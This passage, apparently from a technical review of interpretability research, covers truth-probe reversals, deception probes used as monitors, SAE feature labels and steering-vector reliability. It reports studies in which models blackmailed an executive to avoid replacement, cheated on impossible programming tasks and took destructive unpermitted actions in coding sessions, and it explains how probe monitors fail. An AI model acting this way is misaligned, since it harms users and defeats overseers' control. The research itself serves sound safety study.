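Poulis and colleagues placed "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the new truth directions were almost at right angles to the old ones. Probes fitted without the added text also lost much of their accuracy at particular layers, so the low cosines did not come only from directions along which activations barely vary. When they kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the truth directions stayed close to the original ones.

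Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured $\theta$ when a model reads a relevant document before a statement. They told four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute each statement, with and without the document. In each case they subtracted the activation for the false completion from the activation for the true one, and $\theta$ is the angle between the two resulting vectors. The average angle was near 90 degrees in early layers and fell sharply in the middle ones. It was lowest near layer 15 in the two larger models and between layers 20 and 25 in the smaller ones, then levelled off or rose again. Documents that contradicted what a model had learned in training produced larger angles than documents that agreed with it. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, contradicting documents turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than random or unrelated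 text did.

These are rotations, mostly with some lengthening of the vector, and Adarsh and colleagues do not report reversals. Vectors for individual statements could still have turned past 90 degrees without this showing in an average. The agreement in the middle layers may also come partly from the design, because each vector includes the difference between being told to support a statement and being told to refute it, with or without the document. So the study gives stronger evidence that context moves truth directions than it does that a probe fitted without documents would keep its sign when a document is present.

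### Over the course of a conversation

The clearest reversals since the work on negation come from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes–no questions, followed each one with the right answer and then with the wrong answer, and fitted a factuality probe to the activations at the answer. Their summary measure is a margin,

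$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $q_i$ is a question, and $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are its right and wrong answers. A negative margin means that wrong answers score as more factual overall.

In the simplest test, the user announced that it was opposite day, and two example questions with wrong answers followed. The margin shrank after the announcement and was negative by the end of the examples. A probe for ethical answers also reversed. The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, so the probes may have been tracking the answer expected in the conversation. The ally and rival game had the same ambiguity. Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day conversations, labelled by factual correctness, to the fitting data and used the improved probe from then on.

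The improved probe still reversed when the researchers replayed two conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. One was a published dialogue about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. After each conversation, the probe's margin was negative on questions about that conversation's topic but roughly unchanged on generic questions. The model's accuracy also fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on the consciousness questions and from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions, but stayed at 95% on general facts after both conversations.

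A developer who ran a quick check late in the conversation, using a set of general facts, would have missed the reversal because it affected only the questions the conversation was about.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the activations reflect the role the model is playing rather than a lasting change in what it knows. When they replayed an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and one denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories moved it much less than conversations did. One extra exchange, in which the model criticised its earlier answers about chakras, brought the margin partway back. This evidence fits role-play well but doesn't identify a mechanism. The explanation makes little difference to a monitor of factual accuracy, because the probe's reading sign on the topic was negative either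 way.

The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion one. Qwen3 14B, a model from Alibaba, reproduced the opposite-day result, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly with no conversation, so there was no sound baseline for the longer test. The study covers only a few conversations, chosen to be dramatic, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The chakra conversation is stronger evidence than the consciousness one because the right answers about a model's consciousness are open to dispute.

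Lampinen and colleagues found a steering direction that made the model answer "yes" more often when added with no conversation present. It had the same effect after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakra conversation it made the model answer "no" more often.

Length and position can also make a probe fail without reversing it. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth probes transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie came earlier. Adding the same phrase to the end of every conversation improved transfer considerably. A test on longer conversations should therefore keep the position where the probe is read as similar as possible. Otherwise, the test can't separate a change in what the reading means from a change in where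 it was taken.

### Frozen and refitted probes

In the conversation tests, the probe stayed the same while the context changed. Many studies instead fit a new probe in each context and compare the scores. If the scores differ, refitting makes it impossible to tell whether the difference comes from the activations or the fitted direction.

Jayabahu compared the approaches using 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals, all given to Llama-3.1-8B with the same weights. For each of the 14 wordings other than the reference, Jayabahu scored rival trials with a frozen probe, fitted on ally trials under the reference wording, and with a probe refitted on ally trials under the new wording. At the final layer, the frozen probe's truth AUROC ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, while the refitted probes' ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The refitted probes' scores alone would suggest that some wordings reverse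 the model's representation of truth.

The gap between the frozen and refitted probes was largest under the most forceful wording, which told the model to apply the lying rule to every request from a rival without exception. On held-out ally trials under that wording, both probes were 100% accurate. On rival trials under the same wording, the frozen probe was 98.6% accurate and the refitted one 8.0%.

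Differences in how often the model lied don't explain the spread in refitted scores. Two wordings produced lies on 80.3% and 80.5% of rival trials, yet their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Across the 12 pairs of wordings with similar lying rates, the refitted scores differed by a median of 0.335. The frozen scores differed by a median of 0.025 in the ten pairs where both wordings had one. The activations changed with the wording, and from layer 16 they changed more on rival trials than on ally trials for all 14 wordings, but this did not reverse the frozen direction's reading. The refitting itself is the more likely cause. Ally trials don't settle which of two meanings the probe learns, so a modest change in the activations may be enough to switch it from one to the other. Jayabahu tested only one reference wording and one kind of probe, so another starting point might have given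 a less stable frozen direction.

Freezing a probe is also risky, because its reading can reverse when the task changes. Jayabahu took a direction fitted on both roles in the original game and applied it to the version in which the model must infer the bit. On a reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, the truth AUROC fell to 0.282, whereas probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000. The comparison is loose, because the model deceived on only 23.5% of the rival trials in the new task and the two kinds of probe were scored on different subsets. But the frozen probe still scored below chance, despite being fitted with the recommended mixture of roles.

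Changing the prompt template, a smaller change, did much less harm. Jayabahu fitted a probe on two of the four prompt templates for the inferred bit and froze it. The probe's AUROC on the other two templates was between 0.93 and 0.98 from layer 28 onwards.

A deployed monitor is a frozen probe, so the frozen probe's score predicts how it will behave. The refitted probe's score helps explain a failure. The table lists the main combinations of the two scores, with both probes scored on the same trials from the new context.

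| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Near 1 | The reading sign carries over to the new context |
| Near 0 | Near 1 | The information is available, but the original direction now reads it in reverse |
| Near 0.5 | Near 1 | The information is available, but the original direction has lost it |
| Near 1 | Near 0 | The refitting data leave the meaning open, and the new fit follows a different property |
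| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | A linear probe does not find the property in this context at this layer |

### Depth profiles

Reading from late layers doesn't always avoid a reversal. Negation reverses probes in early layers but not later ones, whereas in the ally and rival game the reversal appears in later layers. In Jayabahu's reward-trained Llama-3.1-8B, the ally-fitted probe's truth AUROC on rival trials was 1.000 at layers 10 to 13, fell to 0.000 at layers 18 to 21 and recovered only slightly by the final layer. Late layers are closer to the output, so their activations may more strongly reflect the answer the model is about to give.

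The change can also be abrupt. In one training run of Gemma-2-9B, the ally-fitted probe's AUROC fell from 0.354 at layer 26 to 0.008 at layer 27. A researcher who sampled every eighth layer would see a reversal but could not say where it began. In the conversation reversals in Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, factuality became readable at around layers 24 to 26, and the reversal was fairly stable from there on. No fixed depth would have avoided all three problems, so it is worth plotting AUROC at every layer, with a separate curve for each context.

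### A procedure for testing the reading sign

The contexts most worth testing are those where the property appears without its most likely proxy, or the proxy without the property. For a truth probe, these include negated statements, instructions to answer falsely, documents that contradict what the model has learned, conversations in which the model has already taken a false position, and users who state a wrong belief. Ying and colleagues found that probes fitted on ordinary truth had AUROCs of only about 0.55 when a model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. This is a loss of signal rather than a reversal, but a monitor using these probes would still miss the lies.

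For conversations, the researcher can ask the same questions after every turn, each with a right and a wrong answer. The set should include questions on the topic of the conversation as well as general facts. If the probe's reading reverses only on the topic questions, the probe has the problem that Lampinen and colleagues found. If the reading also goes wrong on the general facts, the probe may have stopped working in conversations of that length.

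Tests should also combine contexts, because a probe that works on negated statements in a fresh prompt may fail on them at turn ten. Two polarities, three instructions and four points in a conversation make 24 combinations. With 50 true and 50 false examples in each, an uninformative probe's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.058, so a value of 0.33 is about three standard deviations below chance. Testing 24 combinations at 32 layers gives 768 values, and roughly one of them would fall below 0.33 by chance. A low value at a single layer should therefore be checked on a fresh sample before it is called a reversal. Low values across many neighbouring layers are stronger evidence, but they aren't independent confirmations because those layers share much of their content.

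Each combination of layer, context and conversation turn needs its own AUROC, because pooling can hide a reversal. In the worked example above, ordinary statements score +3 when true and −3 when false, while negated statements score −1 when true and +1 when false. The probe's AUROC is therefore 1 on ordinary statements and 0 on negated ones. If we pool equal numbers of both, three of the four kinds of true–false pair are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75, which could be mistaken for the result of a mediocre probe that works everywhere.

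The monitor should use the layer whose lowest score across contexts is highest, chosen on one part of the data and confirmed on another. The researcher should also record which token the probe reads, since chat formats differ. Llama's marker for the start of a reply is several tokens long and Gemma's is shorter, so "three tokens before the answer" is a different place in each. In a simpler version of Jayabahu's game, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B was reversed at the last token of the prompt but not two tokens earlier.

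A report of the test should give the frozen and refitted scores side by side for every context, with the number of examples and a measure of uncertainty. It should also give the error rates at the threshold the monitor will use, because AUROC does not change when all scores shift equally. Lampinen and colleagues found that the scores of both right and wrong answers drifted towards "not factual" after the consciousness conversation. Such a drift would cause more false alarms, even on questions where the probe still ranked the answers correctly.

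## Naming a feature without assuming what it does

Unlike a probe, an SAE feature has no name until someone looks at the texts on which it is most active. That name describes when the feature is active. It is not evidence of the effect of adding the feature, because nobody has yet changed the model.

### How a feature gets its name

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for naming a feature. Software runs a large collection of texts through the model and records how active the feature is on each token. It then passes the texts where the feature is most active, often with a few where it is less active, to an explainer model, which writes a short description. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, publishes many such descriptions.

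The procedure comes from earlier work on neurons, the individual units inside a layer. In 2023 Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. They scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity on ten texts, including five from among those that activated the neuron most. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, then tested 300 descriptions from the top-scoring 0.6%. On average, a neuron was active on only 64% of the test sentences that fitted its description, and the description fitted only half of the passages that activated the neuron.

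Such descriptions could still score well because so few of the ten texts could contradict them. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a neuron is active only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". This description would almost always get a perfect score, since five randomly chosen texts will rarely include "2001".

Huang and colleagues also tested causal effects, using tasks that depend on a concept, such as completing "The capital of Canada is". They replaced some of the model's neuron values on one prompt with those from another prompt, and checked whether the answer changed to match the second prompt. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activity correlated with the concept in the test inputs did much better, so useful neurons existed but the descriptions did not identify them. These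 results are for single neurons in a small, old model. Researchers turned to SAEs partly because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but later work found a similar gap between description and effect in SAE features.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each SAE feature one score for detecting a concept and another for producing it. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the feature's direction would favour most if it acted on the output directly. Multiplying the direction by the model's output weights identifies these tokens.

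For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 sentences on which the feature is strongly active and find the most active token in each. The score is the share of these tokens that are on the list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and add the feature at a high strength:

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

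Here $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, $r$ is its rank among all tokens, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. When that token ranks near the top, the factor in brackets is close to 1, so the score is roughly the rise in the token's probability.

Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 2,600 features from Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 from Gemma 2 9B. Most features that scored high on one scored near zero on the other. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third had high output scores. Features in between scored low on both.

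One feature in layer 8 of the smaller model activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. Adding it at moderate strength had no useful effect, and adding it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". When Arad and colleagues added it to a story about a woman seeing someone in a crowd, the model wrote fluently about a girl's messy hair. Naming this second feature only from the tokens that activate it would have missed what it does.

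A few features scored high on both, but even those were unreliable for steering. One activated on "contact", and adding it made the model repeat "lenses".

Choosing features by output score improved steering. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average result from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. These are gains of about 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold over Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered rerun. They report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare with the benchmark's original figures, which were lower than the rerun's. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not the most effective for steering it.

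The output score can miss a feature that suppresses its own concept. On a neutral prompt, the listed tokens are usually very unlikely to begin with, so a feature that makes them even less likely will score about zero, the same as a feature that does nothing. To find such a feature, a researcher needs prompts on which the model would otherwise produce the concept.

### Descriptions drawn from outputs

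Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to improve feature names by giving the explainer model evidence of how each feature affects the output. One method uses the tokens whose scores the feature's direction raises or lowers most through the output weights. The other adds the feature to the model's activations on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most.

They tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first group activated the feature more on average. In the output test, a judge model was given three sets of texts, one written with this feature added and two written with other features added, and had to pick the set that matched the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

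Descriptions from active texts generally did better on the input test, and those from outputs did better on the output test. On the output test for residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge picked the right set 49.2% of the time with descriptions from active texts and 56.5% with descriptions from the output weights. Combining both kinds of evidence raised the figure to about 66%. Even the best descriptions therefore failed to identify a feature's effect about a third of the time, though Gur-Arieh and colleagues say the output test is fairly noisy.

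They also compared 100 pairs of descriptions by hand. The two descriptions were similar in 41 pairs and had no clear relation in 13. In the other 46, they were related and more informative together than separately. For example, one feature was active on sentences about business competition, and adding it produced talk of war, so it may track phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so mismatches are probably more common among features in general.

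These descriptions still don't establish the sign of a feature's effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the explainer both the tokens that a feature promotes and those it suppresses, and acknowledge that they did not distinguish between the two, so a description can name the right topic but get the sign wrong. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports a feature that seemed, from the texts that activated it most, to represent an AI's disclaimers about itself, but adding it at high strength removed the disclaimers.

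Recording each observation separately is safer than combining them in one word. The entry for the "contact" feature could read "active on the word 'contact'; adding it produces 'lenses'; subtracting it not tested". In the pharmacy example, the label "active on replies that mention overdoses, mostly warnings" would have given the engineers less reason to set an alarm than "overdose" did.

### Peaceful vectors and destructive actions

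Names such as "peaceful" and "paranoid" also lead people to expect good or bad behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which this expectation was wrong.

Anthropic's researchers collected internal coding sessions in which the model had, without permission, done something hard to undo, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete or changing a live database in response to a diagnostic question. They cut each transcript just before the destructive step. They then had an earlier version of the model, in which the problem was more pronounced, continue the transcript while they added or subtracted different directions.

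Adding vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Vectors for frustration and paranoia made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. Less surprisingly, so did vectors for perfectionism, caution and analytical thinking.

Anthropic also looked at transcripts without steering, in case the result was an artefact of it. They compared the turns just before a destructive action with the turns before a harmless response in which the model stopped to think. The positive-emotion vectors were more active before the destructive actions, while the negative-emotion and rigour vectors were less active. These readings agreed with the steering results, so only the human expectation about the emotions had the wrong sign. By contrast, the "unsafe and risky code" feature in the same system card was active during a risky action, but adding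 it could suppress the action.

All the harmless examples in this comparison began with deliberation, so the difference in activity may predict whether the model is about to deliberate rather than whether it is about to cause damage. Anthropic also tried a large panel of directions and reported the groups with reliable effects, so the result does not mean that every pleasant emotion is dangerous.

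Anthropic suspects the explanation resembles rumination in people, who tend to dwell on problems and feel less able to act when in a bad mood. On this hypothesis, negative emotion vectors push the model to stop and think, which gives it more chance to notice a risk, while positive ones push it to act immediately. The changes in deliberation fit this hypothesis but do not prove that deliberation caused the changes in behaviour. A stronger test would make the model think for the same length of time in every run. If the emotion vectors still changed the rate of destructive actions, the hypothesis would be incomplete.

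### Calm and desperation in the blackmail tests

Five days before the system card, Anthropic had published *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), whose results fit ordinary expectations much better. Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, to write stories in which characters felt each of 171 emotions, then ran the stories back through the model and took a vector for each emotion from the activations. The vectors tracked meaning as well as emotional words. When a user reported taking Tylenol, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the reported dose rose to dangerous levels.

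The researchers then tested the model in a scenario where it manages a fictional company's email. The model learns that another system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate, while the "calm" vector lowered it. The vectors had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks that the model could not solve honestly.

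| Behaviour | Adding a calm or peaceful vector | Adding a negative-emotion vector |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions in coding sessions (Mythos Preview) | More | Fewer (frustration, paranoia) |
| Blackmail in a fictional company (Sonnet 4.5) | Less | More (desperation) |
| Cheating on impossible programming tasks (Sonnet 4.5) | Less | More (desperation) |

Calm made behaviour worse in one setting and better in the others. The reason cannot simply be a difference between programming and social situations, because calm also reduced cheating on the programming tasks.

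The results may differ partly because they involved different negative emotions. Desperation is a reason to act quickly, whereas paranoia is a reason to hesitate. Another result from the blackmail tests supports this distinction, since subtracting the "nervous" vector increased blackmail. Nervousness seems to have restrained the model there, much as paranoia did in the coding sessions. The effect of anger depended on its strength. Whether an emotion is pleasant is therefore a poor guide to its effect, even within the blackmail tests.

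The conflicting results for calm remain unexplained. The bad actions may come about differently. In the blackmail example that Anthropic describes, the model arrives at the threat through reasoning that includes "only 7 minutes remain", so calm could weaken the motive. The destructive coding actions typically happen when the model does not stop to reason, so calm could remove a useful pause. The two models also differ, as do the exact vectors ("calm" in one case, "peaceful" and "relaxed" in the other). Running the same vectors on both kinds of task in one model, and recording how much it reasons, would show which of these differences matters.

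Some evidence from other models suggests that the blackmail result generalises. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a case study on the forum LessWrong, used Gemma 3 12B in a scenario where it resorted to blackmail about two-thirds of the time. A direction that tracked the decision to blackmail could be read from the activations but resisted standard steering, while steering with a "desperate versus calm" direction could raise or lower the blackmail rate. *Gemotions*, a replication with Gemma 4 31B, found blackmail rates of 86% without steering, 89% with desperation added and 82% with calm added. These differences are small, though in the expected direction. If there were 100 runs in each condition, the standard error of the 86% rate alone would be about 3.5 percentage points.

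Anthropic suggests monitoring emotion vectors for early warnings of bad behaviour. The coding results show that such a monitor would need to set each vector's sign separately for each kind of behaviour. A monitor that treated frustration as a warning and peacefulness as reassuring would have been wrong about destructive actions. The vectors also track other people's emotions, so the "desperate" vector activates when the model reads someone else's desperate email. The tone of the model's text isn't a reliable guide either, because adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating about as much as subtracting the "calm" vector did, but sometimes left the text composed and methodical.

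### Deception features and claims of experience

With emotion features, researchers can at least count the bad actions, but a feature's sign is much harder to establish when nobody knows the right answer to the question being asked. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) studied how steering with features named for deception and roleplay affects a model's claims about its own experience.

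Researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B using features with names such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". In each trial, they either subtracted or added two to four of these features, chosen at random. They told the model to focus on its own focus and to keep feeding its output back into its input. After it responded, they asked whether it was subjectively conscious at that moment and told it to answer honestly. The model said it was conscious in 96% of 50 trials with the features subtracted and 16% of 50 trials with them added.

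Adding roleplay features produced fewer claims of consciousness, though many people would have expected more if such claims are an act. Berg and colleagues suggest that the denials may be the act instead. On this reading, training has taught the model to deny experience, its denials depend partly on a mechanism for deception, and subtracting the features makes it more honest. They also argue that training models not to report experience could teach them to conceal their internal states.

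Their main support comes from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The average truthfulness score was 0.44 with the features subtracted and 0.20 with them added, and it was higher with subtraction in 28 of 29 categories. So on factual questions the features' effect roughly matched their names. But this comparison does not show how much of the gap came from subtraction raising the model's accuracy above normal and how much from addition lowering it. Only an increase above normal would support the idea that subtraction makes the model more honest than usual.

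Steering in either direction produced no claims of experience after a prompt about Roman history, a prompt about consciousness as a concept, or no introductory prompt. If steering simply pushed the model towards answering "yes", it should have produced such claims there too, unless the denials were too firm for this amount of steering to change. The features also had little or no consistent effect on violent, sexual or other content that models learn to avoid, so subtracting them does not seem to weaken safety training in general. It could still weaken the specific habit of denying consciousness.

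Another explanation is that the features represent a topic. One is named "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature", and texts that activate such a feature probably discuss being artificial. Subtracting it might remove the idea of being a machine from the reply, leaving the prompt's talk of focus and presence to shape it. Adding it would bring the idea back. Some of the denials produced with the features added fit this explanation, including "I am a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", which sounds more like text about deception than a plain lie.

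Berg and colleagues also raise the possibility that the model imitates human descriptions of experience without representing the imitation as roleplay, in which case subtracting roleplay features would not prevent it. More generally, Berger and Dung (2026) argue in *Mask or Mind?* that it is unclear what different roleplay theories predict. Whether roleplay features should increase claims of consciousness depends on which character the model is playing. A model playing a helpful machine would deny being conscious, and more roleplay could make its denials firmer.

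Other experiments also give reasons to doubt that reducing a "deception" feature makes a model more honest. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) steered Qwen 3-4B with the ten most common of 112 features it had linked to deception. (Transcoders are similar to SAEs, but they learn to reproduce what a part of the model computes.) Subtracting the features made every deceptive response non-deceptive, as expected. But adding them also made half of the deceptive responses non-deceptive, while turning 21% of the non-deceptive ones deceptive. If steering in either direction can stop deception, part of the effect may come from disturbing the model rather than from making it honest.

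Subtracting a direction associated with deception can evidently make a model fabricate more. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), subtracting one such direction at a strength of 0.5 lowered a judge's average fabrication score from 6.2 to 2.3. At a strength of 1.0, the score rose to 20.4, although the text remained coherent. Six random directions at a strength of 1.0 gave scores between 4.1 and 10.5, so general disturbance is unlikely to explain the rise.

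Several tests could help to separate the readings of Berg and colleagues' result:

| Test | Result favouring the honesty reading | Result favouring a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the features during unsteered denials | They are more active than in other statements about being an AI | They are inactive, or equally active in true statements about being an AI |
| Ask about false human traits, such as having eaten breakfast | Subtraction does not increase these claims | Subtraction increases them as well |
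| Reverse the question, so that "no" claims experience | The model still claims experience | The model still answers "yes" |
| Subtract unrelated features of matched size | Claims of experience do not increase | They increase by a similar amount |

The breakfast question is especially useful because its correct answer is known. If subtracting the features made the model claim to have eaten breakfast, greater honesty would be a poor explanation for its claim to be conscious. The questions would have to follow the same self-referential prompt, because Lampinen and colleagues found that a factuality probe could reverse on questions about consciousness after a conversation on that subject. Good results on TruthfulQA therefore do not establish the features' sign in this setting.

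Researchers could also train a model to deny a harmless, known fact about itself, such as the presence of a hidden instruction, and check whether subtracting the features makes it admit the fact. They could train a second model to assert a falsehood about itself, to test whether subtraction restores the truth or only reverses whatever answer the model learned. If both models then gave the true answer, it would be more credible that subtracting the features makes a model more honest, though a model can sincerely report an experience it does not have. Berg and colleagues do not claim that their results show consciousness.

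## Measuring the steering effect input by input

Most of the steering results so far are averages over many prompts, and an average can hide reversals. Suppose adding a direction moves a behaviour by +3 on 60% of inputs and by −2 on the other 40%. The mean change is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = +1, which looks like success, although steering backfires on 40% of inputs. The mean can be positive even when the behaviour moves the wrong way on most inputs. For example, if it moves by +10 on 30% of inputs and by −2 on the other 70%, the mean change is +1.6.

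Researchers call an input anti-steerable when steering moves the model's behavior the wrong way on that input. Finding these inputs requires measuring the effect on each input separately. They are a different problem from inverted-steering vectors, which reverse on average and not only on some inputs.

### A slope for each question

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) made the first broad measurement of this kind in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 datasets of two-choice questions, most of them written by a language model to test for a particular trait. One dataset tests whether a model believes that humans are not watching it. A typical question asks whether the model would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved", and answering "Yes" shows the trait. For each dataset, they averaged the difference between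 the activations for the two answers and used this average as a steering vector at one middle layer. The models were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, which are now several generations old.

Before a model picks its next token, it gives every candidate token a score called a logit. Tan and colleagues took the logit of the answer that shows the trait minus the logit of the other answer. Call this difference $m$. They measured it at seven steering strengths $\alpha$, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line. Since these strengths add up to zero and their squares add up to 7, the slope of the line is

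$$\text{slope} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{\alpha} \alpha\, m(\alpha)$$

A question with a negative slope is anti-steerable. The slope for a whole dataset is the mean of the slopes for its questions, so it can hide reversals, as described above.

Slopes varied widely in every dataset, and the share of anti-steerable questions, those with a negative slope, ranged from a few per cent to nearly half. A share near half is hard to interpret, because a vector with no relation to the trait would also push about half of the questions the wrong way. If the slopes are scattered around zero, the vector probably does very little. If they fall into two separate clusters, one positive and one negative, the vector has a real effect, but in opposite directions for two kinds of input. Tan and colleagues found both patterns. Two clusters were more common in datasets with a low median slope, such as one about preferring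 small immediate rewards to larger later ones.

A straight line often fit individual questions poorly, with a typical error larger than the slope. The sign of a shallow slope is therefore weak evidence of how steering affects that question.

### When the vector steers the answer format

Some of the variation came from the format of the answers. Tan and colleagues randomised whether "A" or "B", and "Yes" or "No", stood for the trait, so that the vector would not simply encode one of those tokens, but many vectors still worked much better when a particular letter or word was the trait answer. Which letter worked better differed between datasets, while "Yes" was usually easier to steer towards than "No".

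A simple model shows how this can reverse the effect on half of the inputs. Suppose that adding the vector raises the preference for the trait answer by $e$ on every question, and the preference for the word "Yes" by $u$. The total effect is $e + u$ where "Yes" is the trait answer and $e - u$ where "No" is. With $e = 1$ and $u = 2$, half of the questions move by +3 and half by −1, and the mean is +1. Randomising the answers balances "Yes" and "No" in the labels, but the vector may still raise the preference for "Yes" through its effect on later layers.

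This format effect is different from the familiar tendency of models to prefer one option, which changes the starting value of $m$ but not its slope. Correcting for that preference would not remove the format effect. Format explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others, so other causes must exist. The format effect is easy to test for by asking each question again with the answers swapped. If the steering effect changes sign, the vector is acting on the format more than on the trait.

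Tan and colleagues also tested vectors fitted with an ordinary prompt under prompts that told the model to show more or less of the trait, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans". Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompt mostly remained easy to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen, although steering was weaker on average under the new prompts. These figures compare whole datasets, so they don't show whether the steering effect on each question kept its sign.

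The vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. The relationship was weak (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between the difference in behaviour and transfer success), but it is unwelcome because developers usually steer a model towards something it does not already do.

### Better prompts did not remove the reversals

Poor training prompts could be the cause. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 datasets of the same kind. They varied whether the training prompt contained the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the trait, and five worked examples. Of the eight possible combinations, seven are usable, because the positive and negative prompts are identical when all three elements are absent.

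They measured the change in $m$ when they added the vector at strength 1, using 500 held-out questions per dataset. All seven prompt types had a positive average effect, and none was clearly the best. Yet the vector lowered $m$ on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which extends the paper, reports a share of 29% to 43% across prompt types. Even on the six most steerable datasets, the vector lowered $m$ on between 9.5% and 22.5% of questions.

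This measure differs slightly from a negative slope. If adding and subtracting the vector both lower $m$ by the same amount, the slope is zero, but Braun and colleagues would count the question as anti-steerable. Some of the third they report may therefore reflect general disturbance rather than a reversed sign. The measure also treats a change of −0.1 the same as one of −3, and many of these changes would not alter the model's answer.

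Whether steering reverses on a question also depends on the vector. Different prompt types produced vectors for the same trait with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. These vectors tended to succeed on the same datasets, but much less consistently on the same questions. Across questions, the effects of vectors from five-example prompts were even negatively correlated with those of several other vectors. A developer who switches to a new vector therefore can't reuse a list of inputs on which the old one reversed.

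### Why disagreement in the training data reverses the effect

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how reliable a steering vector will be, and both can be computed before steering.

One relevant measure is the agreement among the training differences. For question $i$, let $d_i$ be the activation for the trait answer minus the activation for the other answer. The steering vector $v$ is the mean of the $d_i$, and agreement is the average cosine similarity between each $d_i$ and $v$. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

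Suppose that the answer to question $i$ responds only to movement along that question's own difference $d_i$. Adding $v$ then changes $m$ in proportion to $d_i \cdot v$, so the effect reverses when the angle between the two vectors exceeds 90 degrees, as with truth directions that turn in a new context. Because $v$ is the average of the $d_i$ over the training questions, the average of $d_i \cdot v$ over those questions is $v \cdot v$, which is positive for any nonzero $v$. Under this assumption, the average effect on the training questions is therefore positive even if many of them reverse.

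The example at the start of this section fits this pattern. Suppose 60% of the differences extend 3 units along some axis, 40% extend −2 units, and everything else cancels out. Their mean is a vector 1 unit long, and adding it produces effects of +3 and −2.

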